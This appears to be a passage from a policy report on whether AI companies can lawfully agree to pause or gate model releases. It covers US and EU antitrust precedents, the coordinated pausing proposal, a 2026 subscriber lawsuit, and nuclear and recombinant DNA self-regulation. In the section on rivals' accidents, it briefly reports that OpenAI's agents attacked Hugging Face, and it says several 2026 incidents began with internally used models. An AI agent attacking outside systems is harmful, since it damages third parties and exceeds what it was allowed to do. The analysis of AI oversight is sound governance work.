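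The Justice Department and the FTC can sue over an unlawful agreement. So can state attorneys general and private customers, who can recover three times their losses. A friendly administration therefore cannot promise a company that it won't be sued.

Suppose that 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an unlawful three-month delay made the service worth 5% less to them. They have lost $150 million, which US antitrust law triples to $450 million in damages, and any one of the companies might have to pay the whole sum. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could afford that, and would probably worry more about years of litigation and a court order ending the agreement. Executives can also go to prison under the Sherman Act, but prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret price-fixing and similar schemes.

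### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The most difficult precedent for supporters of release gates is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and produce shoddy designs that would endanger the public.

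The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and a court could not decide otherwise for one profession. The Court added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the law in force.

The engineers' defence has the same form as the race argument for release gates: competition makes suppliers careless, so they should agree to compete less. Even if AI companies escaped the per se rule, a court might refuse to consider that argument under the rule of reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some room for a more lenient view of AI, because the harms could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction.

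That difference might hurt the companies as much as it helps them. The rule of reason counts benefits to competition, such as better products for customers. A gate that stops a chatbot from giving users dangerous medical advice improves the product. But the companies would find it hard to claim a benefit to competition from a gate that stops a terrorist from using the model to make a weapon, because it protects people who aren't customers. They may therefore have the weakest legal defence for the most important gates.

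### Standards that competitors write together

Competitors often write safety standards together, and courts usually judge this under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court explained the conditions in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). A private fire-safety association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued and won $3.8 million in damages before trebling. The Supreme Court upheld the award, even though the steel makers had technically followed the association's rules.

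The Court observed that a product standard is implicitly "an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". But it said that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result.

The ruling is encouraging for a common AI test, provided that the companies do not control the vote. The legal risk is clearest if open-weight models would fail the test and the founders' hosted models would pass. A developer that lost customers because of such a test could bring much the same case as the plastic-pipe maker, and would request the minutes of every meeting as evidence.

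### A scheme for pausing after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed proposal for an agreed halt in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
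3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when their models meet certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a model from company A turns out to be able to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. A stops, and so do B and C if they are building something similar, even though their own models have not failed any test. This is sensible for safety, since models of similar size and training tend to gain similar abilities at about the same time. It is also the step that causes the most legal trouble, because one company's product comes off the market when another company's model fails.

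Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table lists them from least to most legally risky under US antitrust law, following Felstead's assessment.

| Version | What the companies promise | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing required by law | Nothing to each other | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
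| Mutual auditor | Each promises the same outside auditor that it will pause after a failure, its own or another developer's | Considerable, with a plausible argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | Each promises the others that it will notify them and pause | Highest, because a court may apply the per se rule |

The mutual auditor helps because an independent body applying fixed tests looks less like a cartel. But a court can still treat the companies' separate contracts with the auditor as a single conspiracy, with the auditor as its hub, if each company signed because it knew the others were signing.

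Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. He lists commitment, duties to notify, verification, and consequences for defection. A lawyer trying to reduce a company's legal risk would want to remove the verification and the consequences, but without them the pact would probably collapse, as in the earlier example of two firms.

Companies have more freedom if each acts alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a Section 1 complaint must allege facts suggesting an agreement, not just similar conduct. Anthropic can therefore say that it will take stricter precautions once it is confident that others are doing the same, and a rival can decide to follow after reading this. Their claim to have acted independently is weaker if the two have discussed the matter beforehand.

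OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and to start assisting it, is harder to reconcile with competition law. Felstead thinks that a promise only to stop competing might count as one company's own decision. But the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, on terms to be settled case by case, and depending on those terms, the resulting agreement could be anticompetitive.

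### Whether a shared test is safer than a shared pause

A shared test is probably safer, as long as the companies do not also promise each other what they will do with the result. Going through the four parts of a gate shows where the risk rises:

| Part of the gate | What the companies might share | Likely treatment in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test methods, results and incident reports | Rule of reason, and probably lawful if they leave out prices and launch plans |
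| Criterion | A common test and passing score | Rule of reason, with close attention to how they wrote it |
| Decision-maker | One outside assessor who announces passes and failures | Rule of reason more likely if each company can still release a model that failed |
| Consequence | A promise not to release a model that fails | Possibly a limit on output, with a risk of per se condemnation |

OpenAI and Anthropic shared evidence in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. As Felstead points out, the models were already on the market, so the results came too late to affect their release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would show each company what its rival was about to sell, and courts worry about competitors exchanging that kind of information.

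A common safety test has advantages over a coordinated pause, even when companies promise not to release models that fail it. Only the company whose model fails has to wait, and it can release the model as soon as it has fixed the problem, so its rivals still have a reason to compete. In a coordinated pause, even companies that have passed every test may have to stop. A common test also helps customers who cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, a benefit that courts can count under the rule of reason.

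The difference between a shared test and a pause could disappear in practice. If the companies set a passing score that none of their next models could reach, and promised to withhold any model below it, a plaintiff would argue that they had agreed to a pause. Limits on how fast capabilities may advance would be even harder to defend, because their declared purpose is to make rivals improve their products more slowly.

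The legally safest design is for the companies to write the test together and for each to decide alone what to do if its model fails. Customers, insurers or a regulator could then press them to comply. But this design gives up the mutual promise, which was the main reason for wanting an agreement. Competition law may partly explain why the White House accord put no condition on release, though President Trump's dislike of slowing down explains it at least as well.

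### European law

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and expressly mentions limits on production and technical development. Unlike American law, it allows any type of agreement, in principle, to qualify for an exemption. The companies must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must also be indispensable, and substantial competition must remain. Companies judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

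Two decisions by the European Commission suggest how it might treat a release gate. In 1999 it allowed Europe's main washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A release gate resembles the washing-machine agreement, which set a minimum standard, if each company stays free to be safer than the gate requires. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would be harder to exempt, although its supporters could argue that safety research is also technical progress.

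### The request for a waiver

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead replied that the company's lawyers might have good reason, under current law, to advise against an agreement to do this.

Congress was already considering a more limited change. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July with a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an AI exemption to defence legislation.

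In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. He said the government would not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

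Amodei and Altman may disagree less than they appear to. Existing law allows companies to draft technical standards together, as Altman implied, but Amodei's plan also included limits on the pace of progress, which carry much greater legal risk.

Officials responded coldly. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions to let them agree to limit development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate outside the antitrust laws. By October the administration was dismissing the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a "broad exemption"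 for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had publicly requested.

Yet Trump himself had signed the White House accord, which commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards. His signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' approval of an arrangement does not give it immunity from the Sherman Act unless Congress has authorized them to grant it. The meetings are probably lawful if the companies keep to technical standards, but discussing launch dates would be as risky as it was before the signing.

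### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paid subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

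Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the subscribers trace the coordination back to the July statement by AI company employees.

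The subscribers object to rivals agreeing among themselves on restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or an agency for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway. If asking whether an agreement is legal helps to prove it illegal, the next company has a reason not to ask, and the government may learn about such plans later.

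The weakest part of the case is probably the claim that there was an agreement. Public approval of a rival's essay is not obviously a commitment to do anything, and Elon Musk's reply contained no promise on behalf of SpaceXAI. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is better evidence, but the work he confirmed was on standards, which companies may lawfully develop together. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything. OpenAI did shelve a model in late September, but it says it did so because of its own test results, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in November.

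No outlet appears to have reported a ruling in *Buist* by early December 2026. In September a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim in a suit by ChatGPT users, who accused Microsoft of forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The alleged wrong was quite different, so that ruling is little evidence of how *Buist* will end. Even a weak case can make lawyers more cautious about what their executives say to rivals.

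### Ways to make cooperation safer in law

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked competition experts of varied political views how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, given the engineers' case. These opinions are anonymous and not from a representative survey, but the experts' reluctance to exempt businesses is notable because a business lobby collected their views.

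The companies have several other options, which offer different degrees of protection:

| Route | Who has to act | What it protects against | Would it cover a promise to withhold a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | A surprise suit by the department | Only if the department accepts the plan |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Uncertainty about how the two agencies would judge a plan | Possibly, but courts could disagree |
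| Existing law on joint research and standards | The companies, by filing a notice | Per se condemnation and triple damages | No |
| Exemption for sharing information | Congress | Suits over shared warnings and assistance | Probably not |
| Defense Production Act | The president | Suits over an approved agreement | Possibly |
| A law that requires the gate | Congress | The whole problem | The companies would not need to promise anything |

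A business review letter is the quickest way to get a specific answer. The companies describe their plan, and the Justice Department replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. ProMarket notes that the department issued several such letters during the COVID-19 pandemic, which let medical suppliers cooperate on protective equipment and medicines. But a favourable letter does not bind the department permanently or prevent private plaintiffs or the states from suing. Felstead suggested in 2025 that AI companies had not asked for a letter because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. The remark about moat-digging gives them even more reason to expect an unwelcome reply.

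Guidelines would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines had "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market, and for joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. The leading AI companies together would probably not have qualified for either. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked them to give companies more certainty about cooperating on standards and safety testing. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason, but a later administration could withdraw those guidelines just as easily.

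The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research and standards work. Courts must judge such work under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss. Joint safety tests would probably qualify. The Act also protects standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures, but that protection does not extend to the companies that take part in them. The protection for joint ventures excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products, so it would not cover a promise to withhold a model. Felstead proposes a narrow amendment for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

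Congress could also copy its 2015 law on cybersecurity, which lets companies exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. It would help developers warn each other about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, and those warnings would be useful evidence in gating decisions, but it would not clearly let developers agree to delay deployment.

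The Defense Production Act goes further in principle, giving companies a defence against antitrust suits if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate. A stage-gating agreement might qualify, since several of the dangers it would address concern weapons and hacking, but the president, who would have to approve it, has rejected a slowdown.

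Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at set thresholds. This may be uncomfortable for supporters of self-regulation, because it means a binding gate is legally safest when it is set by statute rather than by agreement among the companies.

Some critics think the companies want an exemption for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". They would instead set rules for how the companies hold safety talks, as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". This proposal fits the law fairly well, because an exemption is most valuable for the agreements that are hardest to justify, and ordinary technical talks can go ahead without one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety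 work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

*Coordinated Pausing* dealt with what the companies might agree, but how they talk matters too. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that joint work between AI labs can benefit consumers with the right antitrust procedures. In other industries, these often include a written agenda, a competition lawyer in the room, and a ban on discussing prices or launch dates. An outside body can hold each company's test results and publish only what the others need for safety. Representatives of customers and smaller developers could also attend, which would make it harder to write a test that only the largest companies can pass. Under rules like these, the companies could settle on a common criterion within months, but each would still have to decide for itself whether to follow it.

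## Nuclear power and recombinant DNA as precedents

AI companies could probably write a common test without much legal trouble, but they would still need reasons to obey it. American nuclear operators and molecular biologists both found reasons to restrain themselves in the 1970s, before Congress required anything of the kind. The operators founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants. The biologists stopped certain experiments until they had agreed how to contain them.

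### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged confidence in every American reactor. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that following government rules was not enough to make a plant safe, and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards. That year the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. Pate, who later ran INPO, quotes the commission's conclusion in his account of the institute, *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*.

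The standard history is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, which draws on more than a hundred interviews. The title describes the position of the operators, who each had a stake in how the others ran their reactors because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against them all.

The operators also shared financial liability for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, every other operator has to contribute. The commentator Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the founding of INPO. That probably overstates its role, because in 1979 a company could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, far less than it would have lost if it could no longer run the reactor.

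INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes inspections in which a team of 15 to 20 people, including experts on loan from other operators, visits each plant about every two years. They watch the staff at work, test them in a simulated control room, and compare what they see with standards that INPO wrote with the industry. At the end INPO privately gives the company's chief executive a rating from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin is substantially reduced. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company had scored. The ratings are kept from the public, so a poor one embarrasses a company only in front of its peers.

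If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership, which INPO has never needed to do. Suspension would make it hard for the company to get insurance, because the operators' mutual insurer reads INPO's reports. INPO's ratings also affect the company's premiums. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The delayed start-ups are the closest INPO came to a stage gate.

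The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses and inspects the same plants and can close them. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a company to report, INPO has to make sure the NRC hears of it. The NRC also relies on INPO's accreditation of training programmes. A separate board decides on accreditation, and the operators may hold at most two of its five seats.

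### Peach Bottom

INPO's methods failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO told the company's leaders in January 1985 that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". INPO raised the rating to 4 after an inspection in October 1986 found some improvement.

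At about that time the company brought in six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room staff more professional. The engineers tried without success to alert management to the operators' conduct, so they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses in the company's investigation described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

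Even then the company told the NRC that the trouble lay mainly at the plant, not at head office. It first refused to let INPO see its investigation material, and agreed only after a long telephone call from Pate. In September INPO again gave Peach Bottom the lowest rating. In January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board, calling the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation and blaming senior management. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC.

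The company's president sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and accepted responsibility on behalf of senior management (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, and the chairman retired in April. The campaign group TMIA links both departures to INPO's criticism. That summer the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, which NRC correspondence describes as the agency's largest penalty for a utility (NRC, 1988). The proposed fine was less than half a percent of the $300 million that a company spokesman said the enforced two-year shutdown cost.

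INPO recognised the problem at Peach Bottom early and described it accurately, even though nuclear operators fund it. But its private warnings did not change the company, and neither did the three fines the NRC imposed for staff errors in 1983 and 1984. Management changed after the NRC had cut off the plant's revenue and INPO had told the board who was to blame. If AI follows the same pattern, expert evaluators will be most useful where someone else can stop the product.

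The improvement at Peach Bottom may not have reached every part of the plant, or may not have lasted. Two decades later, the watchdog group POGO (2007) wrote to the NRC about videos of security guards asleep there, after a television station had broadcast the story.

### What the safety figures can show

American plants improved a great deal after 1979. INPO gives these figures for a typical plant:

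| Indicator | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Collective radiation dose to workers | Baseline | About one seventh |
| Industrial accident rate | Baseline | About one seventh |

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no uninspected American plants for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of plants into larger companies were associated with a 10% rise in operating efficiency. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the operators' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in ANS's *Jeff Place on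 INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), and names several other bodies that helped.

The indicators are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO was regularly inspecting plants. INPO later called the event a defining moment and had every American plant act on its lessons.

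Safety was also profitable for nuclear operators. A plant that runs at 91% of its maximum produces 44% more electricity than one that runs at 63%. Place told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Many of INPO's recommendations therefore paid for themselves, whereas an AI developer that holds a model at a gate usually loses sales.

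### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters with DNA that could multiply in *E. coli*. He put off the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

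In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to observe a moratorium on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories had no authority over other researchers, but nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted to lift it. Joshua Lederberg worried that any guidelines would harden into law. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists and their universities could be liable if somebody fell ill. The next day most of the participants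 backed a statement that let work resume under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, but deferred the most dangerous experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary bench) to P4 (a sealed facility with airlocks and showers), with biological containment, from EK1 (a standard laboratory strain of bacteria) to weakened strains that should die outside the laboratory. To qualify as EK2, a strain had to pass tests showing that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirmation in animals or people.

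For experiments that inserted random pieces of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*, the main requirements were:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Mice and most other mammals | P3 with EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
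| Highly dangerous disease organisms | Not allowed |

The NIH rules for recombinant DNA research were a stage-gating scheme. A table of containment requirements supplied the criterion, and tests of the laboratory and the bacteria supplied the evidence. Committees at the universities and the NIH made the decisions. Scientists who lacked the required containment could not use NIH money for an experiment, and they could lose their funding if they went ahead anyway. The NIH relaxed the requirements from 1978 as research suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

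The recombinant DNA scheme had a major advantage over anything the AI companies have signed. Before anyone asked to do an experiment, it specified the safeguards each type required and which experiments were not yet allowed.

Scientists led the effort, and most of them worked at universities on public grants. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that this had let them speak freely, and that it would be harder now that so many researchers had commercial ties. The grants also made the rules enforceable. In 1980 a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding.

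Companies did not depend on NIH grants, so the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines did not bind them. Most said they would follow the guidelines anyway. Industrial production required growing bacteria in batches of more than 10 litres, which the guidelines restricted, and some companies asked the NIH for permission to do so. Companies had good reasons to cooperate. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject, none of which passed, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding within the city in 1977. The companies also worked closely with university scientists who had to follow the guidelines.

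The race to make human insulin shows that competitors complied with the recombinant DNA guidelines but could also find ways to avoid their strictest requirements. In 1978 a Harvard team took its experiment to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British centre for research on biological weapons, because it wanted to use natural human DNA. The biotechnology company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and won the race. Genentech's method was probably safe, so in this case the rules pushed competition in a useful direction. An AI company might likewise redesign a model to avoid a gate, and whether that reduced the risk would depend on whether the gate measured the actual danger.

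Nobody is known to have fallen ill because of recombinant DNA research in those years. The precautions may have helped, but the risk was probably low to begin with. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that competitors can keep to a gate than that the gate prevented a disaster. Senator Edward Kennedy also objected at the time that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The same objection applies to talks between AI companies, since the public has no vote in them either.

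### What made the two schemes hold

Four conditions explain much of the success of both schemes, though recombinant DNA research met some of them only in part.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts all | An accident anywhere could lead to the closure of plants everywhere | An escape, or just public alarm, could have brought legal limits on the whole field |
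| Members do not compete on the risky feature | In 1979 most operators were local monopolies | Laboratories raced for discoveries, but few had products to sell |
| Breaches are visible | Inspectors visit, and emergency shutdowns go on record | Scientists have to publish their methods to get credit for a result |
| An outside power can punish | The NRC can close a plant | The NIH can withdraw grants |

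Researchers on AI governance often draw on the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed this work and found it "quite optimistic" that domestic safety rules for AI could build on proven frameworks. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary schemes can serve an important function in AI. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead wants frontier releases to have "layers of redundancy". The optimism is reasonable only to the extent that AI meets the conditions.

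### One company's accident and its rivals

Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI companies increasingly see themselves as "hostages of one another". Events in 2026 partly support him. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Congress worked on bills that would cover every frontier developer, including those whose models had not attacked anyone.

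But an accident at one AI company can also benefit its competitors. A ChatGPT subscriber can switch to Claude in a few minutes, whereas a household in 1979 could not easily change its electricity supplier. When the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models in June, its rivals could keep selling theirs. The public may also blame an AI failure on one company, which is less likely after a nuclear accident. The Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, led Germany to close all its reactors.

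AI companies have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, whose shared premiums, according to the commentator Reddy, give each nuclear operator a stake in the others' safety. AI companies could create a similar stake by contract. Suppose five of them agreed to share equally any damages above $1 billion from an accident at one of them. A $10 billion accident would then cost each company $1.8 billion through the pool. If each had a 1% chance of such an accident each year, a company could expect to pay an average of $72 million a year for accidents at the other four. That is close to the $81.6 million that INPO budgeted for all its work in 2007, so the companies would have good reason to pay for inspectors. However, the 1% chance is a guess, and the pool could not cover the damages from a true catastrophe.

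The nuclear operators also began cooperating only after an accident. The recombinant DNA precedent is more encouraging for AI because the biologists cooperated without one, although they were giving up far less money.

### Competition over the risky feature

This condition is the hardest for AI companies to meet. Nuclear operators could show each other almost everything because a better-run plant in Ohio did not take customers from one in Georgia. AI companies compete on what their models can do, and greater capability often makes a model dangerous.

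The offshore oil industry shows what can happen to the INPO model when members compete. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for oil companies, warning that the industry's reputation depended on its "lowest-performing members". Oil & Gas Journal liked the idea but expected antitrust law and trade secrets to cause more trouble than they had for regulated utilities. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside its lobby group, although the commission had advised against putting that group in charge.

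More recently, Camacho found that only one of nine new reactor companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Scott Morris, an industry consultant, explained that these companies question anything that does not directly add to their profits. Some may join later, since most are years away from selling power. INPO is also already talking to many companies outside the government programme. But start-ups racing each other to market would be expected to hesitate about joining.

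However, INPO's members went on sharing safety information after many electricity markets opened to competition in the 1990s, and kept only matters such as costs and power sales to themselves. AI companies could likewise share safety information and keep commercial information private. If the safeguards do not block too many harmless requests, developers lose little by agreeing on tests for whether a model helps people make nerve agents, because few customers want that help. Agreeing on tests for loss of control is harder, because the remedy may be to give agents less freedom, and customers pay for agents that can work alone. The precedents therefore support shared gates on misuse much better than they support pacing.

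### Whether anyone would notice a breach

A nuclear plant is in one place, and its owner cannot easily hide an emergency shutdown. Even so, General Electric engineers, rather than inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, because the engineers worked beside them on every shift. This supports having evaluators inside AI companies all the time.

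Publication acted as a similar check in biology, because a scientist who cloned a gene with a forbidden method could not win credit for it without describing the method. But this check was slow. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a carrier for the rat insulin gene that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Most people learned of the original experiment months afterwards from a report in *Science*.

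AI has no check of this kind on models that a company uses only internally, where several of the incidents of 2026 began.

INPO kept its findings from the public so that its members would be candid with it. People who lived near Peach Bottom did not know in 1986 that the plant had the worst possible rating, and in 1988 Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to hand over their files. METR has the right to publish its findings about Anthropic, which is better for outsiders, though some companies may be less willing to admit evaluators on those terms.

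### The power behind the agreement

An industry body can be effective without a legal mandate. Lawfare points out that the Frontier Model Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. INPO has no statutory authority or compulsory membership either, but an operator that left would struggle to get insurance and would still be regulated by the NRC. An AI company that left the Forum would face far less pressure, because the sanctions now available against it are mostly weak.

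Supporters can reply that governments have already shown they will intervene. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that US officials improvised controls twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those interventions may frighten a company as much as the NRC does, but they came without published standards, so a company could not know which precautions would have avoided them. Peach Bottom's managers, by contrast, had years of specific warnings from both INPO and the NRC. The threat of intervention would strengthen an industry gate more if the government said in advance that failing the gate could lead to restrictions.

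AI developers also have no funder like the NIH. They raise most of their money from private investors, who may want faster releases. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing are the nearest substitutes because they could refuse to serve a company that skipped a gate, but several of them develop or invest in AI models themselves.

INPO inspected machines that changed slowly, so its experts knew what a well-run plant looked like. The four conditions leave out this advantage. Aalo Atomics, one of the new reactor companies, told Camacho that even applying INPO's methods to smaller reactors raises questions. AI evaluators have to judge systems that may be quite different a year later, and they do not yet have an example of a frontier company that has been run safely for decades.

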